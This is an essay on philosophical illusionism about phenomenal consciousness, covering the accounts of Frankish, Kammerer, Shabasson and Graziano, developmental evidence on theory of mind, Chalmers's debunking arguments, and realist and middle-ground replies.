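Frankish thinks phenomenal consciousness is like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. On his view, a convinced illusionist with a toothache remains strongly disposed to judge that it has a felt quality. This differs from a mere theoretical mistake such as belief in phlogiston, since chemists who gave up phlogiston did not go on seeing it leave burning wood. If a theory is responsible for the illusion, it must be one that people cannot drop by changing their minds.

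Frankish does not explain in detail how the illusion arises, but he makes one suggestion that others have developed. A person's concept of an experience of red might combine a general idea of a simple, immediately known inner property with an ability to recognise one particular sensory state. He compares this to someone at a séance saying "that kind of ectoplasm" while looking at something real that isn't ectoplasm. Frankish leaves open whether the general idea is innate, worked out by each person, or picked up from other people.

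### Kammerer's four principles

Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, thinks illusionists have neglected the hardest part of their task, which is to explain why their view is so hard to make sense of. Someone can easily imagine that her hands are a hallucination, even if it would take a great deal to convince her that they are. But she cannot make sense of the idea that she only *seems* to be having an experience of red.

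People can accept that they sometimes misjudge their experiences. Kammerer mentions a blindfolded student at a fraternity initiation who expects a razor at his throat. Someone touches him with an icicle, and for a moment he judges that he is in pain. It is easy to imagine that he mistook a feeling of cold for pain. The difficulty is that people find it almost impossible to imagine that everything seemed to him exactly as if he were in pain, although he felt none.

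Kammerer's explanation is that the concept of an experience of red has two parts. One is the ordinary concept of red, which people apply to tomatoes and post boxes because they can recognise the colour by sight. The other is a general operator, "experience of", which is the same in "experience of red" and "experience of sweetness". An innate theory of mind gives this operator its content, which Kammerer summarises in four principles:

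1. Appearance: things can appear to a person, correctly or incorrectly.
2. Receptive affection: they appear to her because of an inner state that she undergoes and does not bring about by thinking or deciding. Such states are experiences.
3. Resemblance: a thing appears to her if she is in the inner state that resembles it at least as closely as any other state she could be in.
4. Individuation: an experience of something is the inner state that makes that thing appear.

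Kammerer is describing what he thinks everyone's theory of mind implies, whether or not they could put it into words. He does not believe that perception works this way. The third principle is reminiscent of the replicas in Sellars's story of Jones.

Suppose that Julie is looking at a white ball under a red lamp. The principles apply as follows.

1. Red appears to Julie, so she must be in the inner state that most resembles red. By the fourth principle, this is an experience of red.
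2. She can be in that state although the ball is white. The theory therefore allows red to appear where there is none, and illusions of red are easy to imagine.
3. Now suppose that what appears to Julie is her own *experience* of red. She must then be in the inner state that most resembles an experience of red.
4. Nothing resembles an experience of red as closely as an experience of red does.
5. So Julie is having an experience of red. The theory leaves no room for her to seem to have one when she doesn't.

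Conversely, if Julie is having an experience of red, she is already in the state that most resembles that experience, so it must appear to her. People would therefore think, as Descartes did, that they cannot have an experience without being aware of it or seem to have one they are not having.

A phenomenal realist could accept this account so far, because it only explains a concept. Kammerer also denies that any inner state makes things appear by resembling them. If he is right, nothing fits the concept of experience. He can still say without contradiction that experiences appear to exist, because he uses "appear" in a technical sense, in which something appears to be so if a person is momentarily disposed to believe it and her other beliefs cannot remove that disposition. In this sense, Julie appears to have experiences but has none. In the everyday sense, her experiences don't even appear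 to exist, because by the theory's principles they could appear to exist only if they were real.

Kammerer offers a possible explanation and says he has not given evidence for it. He claims only that if introspection works this way, illusionism would seem absurd even if it were true. He also assumes a broad version of the theory-theory of self-knowledge, which he points out many researchers accept for independent reasons. But two of the researchers he lists, Gopnik and Carruthers, give him less support than he needs, because his account covers only perceptual experiences. Gopnik's evidence is mostly about beliefs, and Carruthers does not think people know their perceptions by interpreting themselves.

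He has some indirect support for the principle of resemblance. Philosophers since Aristotle and Epicurus have explained perception by some kind of likeness, which suggests that the idea comes naturally. It also would not be surprising if an untaught theory were badly wrong, since people's everyday physics wrongly includes a force of suction that pulls dust into a vacuum cleaner.

Most people think a wounded soldier can have a pain he doesn't feel. This finding looks like evidence against Kammerer, whose principles imply that nobody has an experience without being aware of it. He could reply that these people were using "pain" to mean something in the soldier's leg. It would be better to ask people whether the soldier could seem to himself to be feeling pain while feeling none. If most of them found that easy to imagine, Kammerer would have little left to explain.

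### Shabasson's three hypotheses

Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, tries to derive the illusion from three hypotheses. The first, introspective opacity, is that people cannot introspect the brain process that classifies their sensory states. The second, the infallibility intuition, is that people feel they cannot be wrong about how things seem to them. The third, the justification constraint, is that anyone who makes a judgement believes, at least tacitly, that something justifies it. None of these hypotheses is about understanding other people.

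When a shopper looks at a tomato, her brain enters the state that red things normally cause. Another process identifies the state, and she judges that she is having a red sort of experience. She can check whether the tomato is red by looking again, but she can't check her judgement about the experience, which Shabasson suspects is why it feels infallible. She also assumes that something justifies this judgement. She can't appeal to the activity of her neurons, because she has no access to it, so she unconsciously infers that some other property, phenomenal redness, justifies the judgement.

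When she sees a lettuce, she infers phenomenal greenness in the same way. She must take the two properties to be different, since otherwise they would not justify different judgements. Each seems to have no parts, so she cannot suppose that she has noticed a difference between their parts. She therefore concludes that she is directly aware of what each is like.

On this account she has no inner picture of redness, not even a false one. Shabasson thinks nobody can explain to a man born blind what red is like because people have nothing in mind to describe, although they assume they have something that words cannot capture.

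The last step of the inference is doubtful. A woman born blind can judge that red and green look different because sighted people tell her so, without thinking she knows what either looks like. Shabasson could answer that the blind woman relies on testimony, while the shopper has no other source and so assumes she has compared the colours herself. But this would explain only why the shopper *believes* she is acquainted with redness, and illusionists also have to persuade people that there is nothing beyond this belief.

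### Graziano's model of attention

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano (2024) starts with what must happen in a brain for someone to say that she is having an experience. To report that an apple is in front of her, she needs information in her brain about the apple. To add that she has a subjective experience of it, she also needs information about herself. Graziano proposes that she gets this from an attention schema, a simplified model that the brain constructs of its own attention. He uses "attention" to mean the process in which some signals in the brain grow stronger at the expense of others and so have more influence on what a person thinks and does.

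He compares the schema to the brain's model of the body. With her eyes closed, a person can say whether her arm is raised, but she can't introspect its muscles and blood vessels, because the model can help control movement without representing them. The model can also be wrong. After an amputation, it may still include the missing limb, which the person feels as a phantom limb. Similarly, a model can help control attention without representing neurons. It represents attention as something without physical parts, by which the mind takes hold of the apple. When this information reaches the brain's language areas, the person says she has an experience.

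Graziano prefers to call consciousness a caricature rather than an illusion, because the schema represents something real. He therefore accepts only a mild version of the existence claim, on which attention exists but lacks the ghostly quality people ascribe to experience.

His main evidence is that attention and reported awareness nearly always go together, although experimenters can separate them with some difficulty. But they would also go together if attention helped to produce real experiences, so the correlation does not favour his theory over a realist one.

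Shabasson reports Kammerer's criticism that a merely simplified model would produce too weak an illusion. In a stage trick, a woman with a black cloth over her head stands before a black background, and the audience, seeing no head, concludes that she has none. They stop believing it once they learn about the cloth. If people believed in experience only because their model of attention left out the neurons, learning neuroscience should end that belief too. Graziano can reply that people have no more control over this model than over how an apple looks to them. That would explain why the belief persists, but not why leaving out the neurons should make attention seem to be something neurons could not produce.

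### Self-awareness built with other people

*Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* describes how an infant might acquire awareness of her own mind from the people around her. At first her feelings differ only in how good or bad they are and how aroused she is, though she can already recognise basic emotions in other people's faces. When she is upset, her mother shows her an exaggerated sad face. The face reliably follows her state, so she connects the two and begins to represent that state as sadness. Later she also applies her mindreading skills to herself.

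On this account, those skills are largely innate, but children have to learn to use them this way. The article makes the bold claim that the distinctive feel of each emotion develops through this mirroring. It does not claim that the feel is unreal, and things that people construct together, such as marriages, can be real.

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, give a social answer to the meta-problem. They think humans have evolved a strong desire to make themselves understood, and that the concept of qualia can arise only once people share words or pictures for their experiences. They argue that these words and pictures always leave something out, and estimate that the optic nerve carries about ten million bits per second, while someone reading silently takes in about 190. On their account, people who expect to be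 understood completely find every explanation of experience unsatisfying, and conclude that experience is mysterious.

Unlike illusionists, Fernando and colleagues accept that there is more to experiencing pink than judging that something is pink. Their explanation also seems to apply too widely, because nobody could describe every twist in a tangled ball of string either, yet people don't conclude that the string is more than physical.

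### Whether the theory is learned or innate

These accounts disagree about where the theory or model comes from, so evidence from children could help decide between them.

| Account | Origin | A finding that would support it | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kammerer | An innate theory of mind | Children everywhere come to think that nobody can merely seem to have an experience, however little they hear about minds | Whether children come to think this depends on conversation or teaching |
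| Shabasson | Probably an evolved module, though he needs only the intuition of infallibility | Children start to find experience indescribable once they refuse to be corrected about how things look to them | Children find experience indescribable while still accepting such corrections |
| Graziano | An automatic model, shaped by evolution | Children who gain control of their attention early also show early signs of taking themselves to be aware of things | Children control their attention well for years before showing any such signs |
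| *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* | Innate mindreading, which children learn to apply to themselves | Infants whose parents rarely mirror their emotions recognise sadness in others on time but in themselves late | Children recognise states in themselves before they recognise them in others |
| Fernando and colleagues | An inherited desire to be understood, and a learned concept | People become puzzled about experience only after learning shared words for it | People without such words show the same puzzlement |

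Children can report their own seeing and knowing earlier than they can report other people's, which counts against the view that self-awareness always comes second. Defenders of the view can reply that infants seem to pass some nonverbal false-belief tests at around the age of one, long before they can report anything.

The results most relevant to Kammerer's theory are about appearances. According to his first principle, things can appear different from how they are, but most three-year-olds don't say this about the sponge that looks like a rock. That doesn't refute him, since an innate ability may take years to mature, and children may apply a principle before they can answer questions about it. But Meltzoff and Gopnik reported that lessons about false beliefs also helped children with appearances. If a few lessons can teach children part of the theory, the theory looks less like a fixed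 module, unless the lessons only sped up its development.

Kammerer lists Gopnik among the theory-theorists, but they mean very different things by a theory. Gopnik means one that children revise in light of evidence. Kammerer says the theory he has in mind is innate and works unconsciously, so nobody can choose whether to accept it. An illusionist cannot easily combine the two accounts. If adults could still revise the theory, a philosopher who became convinced of illusionism should eventually stop finding it absurd, as chemists stopped believing in phlogiston. But if the theory never changes, three-year-olds must misreport their past beliefs for some other reason, such as poor memory, and those errors, the best-known evidence for the theory-theory, no longer support it.

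Perhaps children learn the theory and later lose the ability to revise it, much as adults who have learned to read cannot look at a familiar word without reading it. Kammerer's explanation would still work, because it requires only that adults cannot set the four principles aside, not that they were born with them. But if children learn the principles, the people around some children might teach them a different theory, in which experiences do not resemble what they are experiences of. As adults, these children might still think illusionism is false, but they should have no trouble imagining that it is true.

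## Whether the evidence shows that phenomenal consciousness does not exist

Being able to imagine that nobody has experiences is not a reason to believe it. Someone convinced by the theory-theory of self-knowledge might think that it provides a reason, by an argument like this:

1. People's judgements about their own minds, including their experiences, are inferences from a theory of mind.
2. Their concept of experience comes from the same theory.
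3. The theory would make people believe in phenomenal consciousness whether or not it existed.
4. So their belief in it is unsupported.
5. Nothing else supports it, and it is very hard to fit into what scientists know about the brain, so phenomenal consciousness probably does not exist.

The first two steps are the process claim and the concept claim, and the last is the existence claim. The argument depends mostly on the third step, and the first two matter mainly as evidence for it. If the third step is true, it hardly matters whether the first two are, because a built-in model of attention like Graziano's could also make people believe in experience.

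### Beliefs and toothaches

The evidence for the first step is mostly about attitudes and choices, such as what a child thought was in a tube or why a shopper preferred a pair of stockings. Even the psychologists who rely most on inference to explain self-knowledge exempt some of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Daryl Bem, who in 1972 came about as close as anyone to claiming that people learn about themselves just as they learn about others. On his view, someone might infer that she likes Thai food from the fact that she keeps driving across town to get it. But he applied this only where "internal cues are weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", so it would not cover a toothache. Nisbett and Wilson also exempted current sensations, and Gopnik exempted the Cartesian buzz, though she thought people easily override such evidence.

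A theory-theorist could try to extend the argument to sensations. If people can infer what they believe without noticing the inference, perhaps they infer that they are in pain in the same way. This possibility is a reason to distrust the feeling that we perceive pain directly, but it is not evidence that we infer it.

The third step has a further problem. On Carruthers's account, people infer their attitudes from sensations, images and inner speech. If these are experiences, we can't assume that people would have made the same inferences without them. An illusionist can reply that the inferences start from brain states with no felt quality. That may be true, but the reply assumes what the argument was supposed to show.

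### The child with earache

Young children with ear infections are often in obvious distress but can't say where it hurts. A child of 18 months may not have the concept of pain. When she learns it, she seems to learn a name for something that has been happening to her all along. Children also have livers long before they learn about them, so learning a concept late doesn't show that the thing it describes was absent before.

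In *Introspective Awareness of Sensations*, the philosopher Christopher Hill (1988) makes a similar point about a baby who has a complicated visual sensation. For the baby to know everything about this sensation, she would have to be born with concepts for all of its qualities or invent new concepts at the moment she uses them. Hill finds neither plausible, and concludes that people can have sensations they are unable to recognise.

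In *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, Giustina and Kriegel explain how someone might be aware of a sensation without having a concept of it. A cat can smell burning toast without having the concept of toast, but it can't smell *that* the toast is burning. They think the same distinction applies to introspection, so a child with earache could be aware of her pain without being aware that it is a pain. Only awareness *that* something is the case requires a concept, and Giustina and Kriegel argue that the usual evidence against introspection, such as Schwitzgebel's, is about this kind of awareness. They think awareness of the sensation itself may even be infallible.

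This would explain how children could be aware of their experiences before they acquire the relevant concept, but it is hard to test because a child who is aware of a pain without classifying it can't tell anyone about it. Sellars would have doubted that awareness without concepts amounts to knowledge, and Giustina and Kriegel only sketch how it could justify a belief.

Some things, such as marriage, depend on people having a concept of them. If experience were like this, a child who lacked the concept of an experience would also lack the experience. *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* comes close to this view about the distinctive feel of emotions. But the view would need separate evidence, and the evidence about colour counts against it, since three-year-olds judge the similarity of colours much as adults do.

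The example of the child with earache shows that learning a concept late is not evidence that the thing it refers to was absent before. It does not refute illusionism, because an illusionist agrees that the child is in a state that makes her cry and denies only that the state has a felt quality, whatever her age.

### Tumours and N-rays

Gopnik called the feeling of directness an illusion of expertise. Her examples of experts include the chess player and a doctor who sees at once that a patient has cancer. The doctor recognises the cancer because of her training, but the cancer is real. Similarly, a surgeon can cut out a tumour that only a trained radiologist can see on an X-ray.

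Other trained observers have seen things that did not exist. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He and his colleagues detected the rays by watching for a slight brightening of a faint light. The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and, in the dark, secretly removed the prism that was supposed to bend the rays. The observers kept reporting the same results.

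The radiologist's observations and the observations of N-rays both depended on theory, and they probably felt equally direct to the people making them. But the radiologist's reports would change if the tumour were not there, while the reports of N-rays did not change when they should have.

Researchers can run a similar test on particular experiences by replacing a red light with a green one and checking that people stop reporting red. But this does not settle whether phenomenal consciousness exists. As *The illusion of conscious experience* points out, illusionists agree that such reports can track something real and deny only that it is phenomenal. To repeat Wood's test, researchers would have to remove the felt quality of an experience, leave everything else in the brain unchanged, and see whether the person still reported it. Nobody knows how to do that, and it would be impossible if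 felt qualities are themselves brain processes.

### Debunking arguments

Suppose a man believes there is a mouse in his kitchen because he hears scratching at night. He then discovers that the noise comes from a branch rubbing against the window. He no longer has a reason to believe in the mouse, although there may still be one.

A debunking argument tries to do to a belief what the branch did to the mouse. It explains why people hold the belief without assuming that the belief is true, and concludes that they aren't justified in holding it. Philosophers have used such arguments against belief in God and in objective moral truths. Chalmers, who is a realist about consciousness, constructed one against his own view in his work on the meta-problem, and he later wrote a separate article on the subject, *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020). His original version has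 two premises:

1. It is possible to explain correctly why people believe what they do about consciousness without bringing in consciousness.
2. If so, people are not justified in holding those beliefs.

It follows that our beliefs about consciousness are not justified, which is the fourth step of the argument from the theory-theory. This does not prove the fifth step, that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, because an unjustified belief can still be true.

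The first of Chalmers's three replies is that a physical explanation might account for what people say about pain, and for their inclination to say it, without fully accounting for what they believe. If someone's belief about her pain includes the pain itself, an explanation that leaves out the pain leaves out part of the belief.

Chalmers also questions whether a belief about experience gets its justification from what caused it. The man with the mouse had only a noise to go on, so the justification for his belief depended on where the noise came from. In Chalmers's view, a person in pain is directly acquainted with the pain, and this acquaintance justifies her belief, whatever happened in her brain beforehand.

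Finally, an explanation can fail to mention one of the causes of what it explains. A physicist could in principle explain why someone believes there is a table in front of her by describing particles, light and nerve cells, without using the word "table". The table would still be among the causes, because it is made of some of those particles. In the same way, a complete explanation in terms of nerve cells might not mention consciousness even if consciousness played a part in their activity. An explanation in terms of a theory of mind would be even less complete, since it would describe what information the brain uses but not what the processing consists of.

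Chalmers thinks that any of these replies can block the argument, but he isn't entirely comfortable with them. If brain processes would make people say that they are conscious in any case, it seems strange that they should also be right. A stopped clock is sometimes right too. He turns this worry into a second argument:

1. There is an explanation of our intuitions about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
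2. If so, and if the intuitions are correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
3. It is not a coincidence.
4. So they are not correct.

This argument concludes that people are wrong about consciousness, whereas the first concludes only that they have no good reason for what they believe. *Consciousness and Coincidence* (Pautz, 2020) offers a version of the problem that Pautz thinks is better than Chalmers's, and considers illusionism as one possible response.

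A realist can say that laws of nature connect brain processes with experiences, so the match is no accident. But then it seems lucky that we don't have other laws, under which people who scream and pull their hands out of a fire would be feeling pleasure. Chalmers thinks it is more promising to say that consciousness helps to cause what people say about it, though he admits that nobody has worked out how. A physicalist who holds that pain simply is a brain process has an easier answer, since a brain process can affect what someone says.

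Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that psychologists can explain why people believe in consciousness. The experiments on children are far from providing such an explanation. They help explain why a three-year-old says "pencils", but not why an adult thinks no description of her nerves could capture how her tooth feels. Kammerer's four principles would explain the adult's belief, but he does not claim to have shown that people's minds contain them. Even a well-supported explanation might not settle whether phenomenal consciousness exists, because realists and illusionists could both accept it but disagree about whether experience was part of what it described.

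### The blindfolded student

Perhaps people's mistakes about their experiences can show that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, though the debunking arguments could not. Hill's favourite example, which he heard from the philosopher Rogers Albritton in a seminar, is a blindfolded student who expects a razor at his throat but feels an icicle. He cries out, and for a split second he believes he is in pain. Then, still blindfolded, he considers the sensation and decides it is one of cold.

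Hill distinguishes two kinds of error. Someone makes an *error of ignorance* when appearances mislead her, as when a white table looks yellow under a yellow lamp. She makes an *error of judgement* when she has the right information but fails to use it properly, as when she glances at a white table that looks white but thinks it is yellow because the table in that room was always yellow before. Hurry, distraction and expectation can cause errors of judgement.

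According to Hill, the student made an error of judgement, taking a sensation of cold for pain because he was expecting pain. Hill thinks errors of ignorance about one's own sensations are impossible, because there is no further appearance between a sensation and the belief about it.

Illusionists need the kind of error that Hill rules out. They hold that experiences falsely appear to people to have felt qualities, which is more than a hasty misclassification. The philosopher Derk Pereboom, who is sympathetic to illusionism, hoped that the example of the student would make such errors easier to accept. Kammerer, himself an illusionist, thinks it does not help. For the example to show the right kind of error, everything must have appeared to the student exactly as if he were in pain, so that he would still have judged that he was in pain if he had had time to attend carefully. But in that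 case, most of us will want to say that he really was in pain for a moment.

Realists have made the same distinction. In the blog post *Could Consciousness be an Illusion?* (2014), a realist philosopher accepts that people can mistake a feeling of pressure for pain, but finds it hard to make sense of the idea that someone could seem to themselves to be in pain and not be.

Pereboom also suggested a reason why people resist the idea of a false appearance of pain. Anyone can check the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler, but we have no independent way to check an appearance of pain. Kammerer replies by imagining physicists who need all the gold on earth to build a single detector for a new kind of particle. They can't check its readings against anything else, but they could still easily imagine that it was faulty. So the lack of an independent check can't be what makes illusionism so hard to imagine.

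The distinction between misdescribing an experience and being wrong that there is one limits what we can conclude from experiments on adults. Students who say that they dream in black and white, or people who say that they see their whole desk clearly at once, may well be misdescribing their experience. But researchers argue that these people are wrong by giving reasons to think that the experience was different from the description. Such errors are a reason to trust people's other reports about their experience less, but however many we find, they do not show that there was no experience at all.

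A patient with Anton's syndrome might be a real example of someone who reports a visual experience and has none. But one leading explanation is that she has vivid mental images. And if she has no visual experience, we would naturally describe her mistake by saying that she lacks something other people have.

### The realists' case

Chalmers's main argument against illusionism is that people sometimes feel pain, and nobody would if illusionism were true. He compares it to the argument of the philosopher G. E. Moore, who tried to prove that there is an external world by holding up his hands.

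An illusionist might say that people do feel pain, in the sense that they detect damage and want it to stop. Chalmers thinks illusionists should not say this, because the obvious claim is that people feel pain in the sense that it hurts. In a dialogue he imagines, an illusionist replies that obvious claims can be false, and that illusionism predicts that people will find this one obvious. A realist agrees about the prediction but says that the evidence against illusionism is the pain itself, not his conviction that he feels it. After that, the two can only repeat themselves. Chalmers admits that the illusionist's side of the dialogue is more interesting, but he thinks the realist is right.

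In *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to critics, Frankish accepts that the intuition that experience is real is very powerful, but thinks we should not trust it. Realists usually answer that they have more than an intuition, because they have a special kind of access to their experiences. Brie Gertler's *Renewed Acquaintance* (2012) defends one account of this access, in which a person sometimes grasps an experience by using its own felt quality to think about it. Someone with a headache might attend to it and think, "It feels like this", where the ache itself supplies the meaning of "this". She could not have had that thought without the ache, so on Gertler's account the ache cannot be an illusion.

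If people are acquainted with their experiences in this way, the debunking arguments fail for the reasons Chalmers gave. But the account does not prove that they are. An illusionist can say that the person with the headache has picked out a brain state and wrongly assumed that "this" is a felt quality. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, argues against direct acquaintance by separating two parts of what realists call phenomenal consciousness. One is a state that is like something for the person in it. The other is her awareness of that state and her knowledge of what it is like. Most realists believe in both, and they need acquaintance to guarantee that this awareness and knowledge are accurate.

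The guarantee is also limited. The blindfolded student could have thought "It feels like this" without error, but he was wrong when he thought "This is pain". Acquaintance might therefore guarantee only that he felt something, leaving almost everything else about the feeling open to doubt.

The 1993 commentary on *How we know our minds* that credited three-year-olds with direct awareness of their thoughts also gave a realist reply to the developmental evidence. It argued that Gopnik had misidentified what is hypothetical about the mind. When a child says she thinks there are pencils in the box, the content of her thought is simply given to her. The hypothetical part is the relation between that content and the world, which she understands only later. The commentary even claimed that people are directly aware of nothing but the contents of their own minds.

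This explains well why children make similar mistakes about themselves and about other people, since both questions require them to compare a thought with the world. It also shows that someone could accept all of Gopnik's results without doubting that people are directly aware of something. But the commentary simply states that contents are given, which Sellars denied. And the content in question is that there are pencils in the box, so a child could be directly aware of that content without the thought feeling like anything.

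Some realists think they can refute illusionism without relying on acquaintance. They argue that an illusion is itself an experience. Someone who sees a mirage has a visual experience of water, so if consciousness were an illusion, at least one experience would exist. Chalmers does not accept this argument. An illusionist can say that the illusion consists of false judgements, or of a tendency to make them, and a false judgement doesn't have to feel like anything. For example, people who wrongly think that they see detail out to the edges of their vision can make that mistake without experiencing the detail.

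Much depends on what "seem" means. A stop sign seems red to a driver, and if she thinks about it, it may also seem to her that the sign seems red. Diamantis calls it a hyper-illusion when the second seeming misrepresents the first. Illusionists need roughly this structure. But Diamantis defines the second seeming as an introspective *experience*, so an illusionist who used the word in his sense would be admitting that there are experiences. Illusionists therefore have to explain seeming without using experience. If they explain it as a tendency to judge, many realists will object that they have left out what it is like to have a toothache.

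Other objections are about what would follow if illusionism were true. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, worries that illusionists who believe everything is physical undermine their own evidence, since people arrived at the physical picture of the world through their experience. An illusionist can reply that scientists need senses that respond reliably to the world, which could work without felt qualities, as a camera does. Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, argues that illusionism undermines illusionists' own moral concerns. If nobody has ever felt pain, it is hard to say what is wrong with torture. An illusionist can point out that the victim desperately wants it to stop. Realists may not think this is enough, but even if they are right, an unwelcome consequence does not make illusionism false.

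### A middle position

Another possible view is that experiences exist but a theory has given people wrong ideas about them. For example, people might be wrong to think that experiences are private, that they can't be put into words, or that nobody can be mistaken about their own.

The evidence is strongest against the last of these ideas. Hill rejects it because of cases like the student's. He also rejects the converse, that people know about every sensation they have, because after looking at something, they usually have firm beliefs about the parts they attended to and only vague ones about the rest. He keeps only the much more modest principle that misleading appearances never cause a person's mistakes about her current sensations. Kammerer's *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences* questions whether people hold beliefs about their experiences with certainty. If they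 don't, certainty may be part of philosophers' theory of experience rather than a theory everyone holds.

The surveys give some support to the same view of privacy. Someone who thinks a wounded soldier can have a pain he doesn't feel may also think a surgeon could discover it before he does. Fernando and colleagues' 2025 explanation of why words seem to fail to describe experiences doesn't require anyone to stop believing in experiences.

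Whether mistakes like these support the claim that phenomenal consciousness does not exist depends on what the concept includes. Nineteenth-century chemists often thought of atoms as indivisible. When physicists found that atoms have parts, they concluded that the chemists had been wrong about atoms, not that atoms do not exist. Chemists who gave up phlogiston, however, concluded that there was no such thing, rather than that it was really oxygen. If experiences have to be private, indescribable and impossible to be wrong about, there may well be no experiences. But if they only have to feel like something, a toothache would still be an experience even if all three ideas were false.

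Chalmers thinks some version of this position is almost certainly true, but that it does little to solve the hard problem. A patient can admit that she might be wrong about her pain and that her dentist understands it perfectly, and still wonder why a damaged nerve should feel like anything. Tartaglia is more critical. He thinks there is no stable position between illusionism and giving up the view that everything is physical. He would say that if all that remains of the pain is what a brain scientist can describe, its felt quality has gone, and that keeping the felt quality leaves the hard problem unsolved.

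In his comments on Chalmers's paper, the philosopher Papineau defends the position that Tartaglia rejects. He agrees that it is important to explain why people find consciousness so puzzling. But he holds that feelings are physical, and that the strong sense that feelings must be something more is a fact about people. On this view, if psychologists discovered that the sense of mystery comes from a theory learned in childhood, nobody would have to stop believing in pain. Kammerer replies that physicalists have had great difficulty explaining how feelings could be physical yet seem so different, which is one reason he became interested in illusionism.

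Experiments on introspection fit the middle position most easily, because they typically show that people are wrong about some feature of their experience. But they don't rule out illusionism, because an illusionist can say that people are also wrong about the felt quality and that experimenters have no way to detect this error.

### What a report of pain is evidence of

Suppose a nurse asks a patient to rate her pain from zero to ten. The patient says seven and adds that nobody else could possibly know what it is like.

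For a realist, the patient's rating of seven is evidence of how much the pain hurts, though it may be weak evidence, because the patient could be distracted or using the scale differently from other people. Schwitzgebel thinks most people are poor judges of their own experience, but he still assumes that they have some sensitivity to it and that we would lose something by trying to do without that sensitivity. His view would make little sense otherwise, because a person can't misjudge an experience she doesn't have.

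An illusionist can take a patient's pain rating of seven as seriously as a realist does. The rating is evidence of a state that the patient hates and that morphine would change, so the nurse has the same reason to give her some. But the rating is not evidence that the state has a felt quality, and more reports like it would not be either, because illusionists also expect people to make them. Realists need other support, and most of them end up appealing to their own pain.

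Someone in the middle would accept the patient's pain rating of seven but be more doubtful about her other claims. She could have learned from other people that pain is private, but she is much less likely to have learned from them that hers was a seven. Researchers could separate the two kinds of report by comparing people who grew up with different ideas about the mind. American students' reports of colour in their dreams changed a great deal over sixty years, probably because opinions about dreams had changed. If patients everywhere said that a burn hurts more than a bruise, but disagreed about whether a pain can exist when nobody feels it, researchers would have more reason to think that the first claim came from the pain and the second from a theory.
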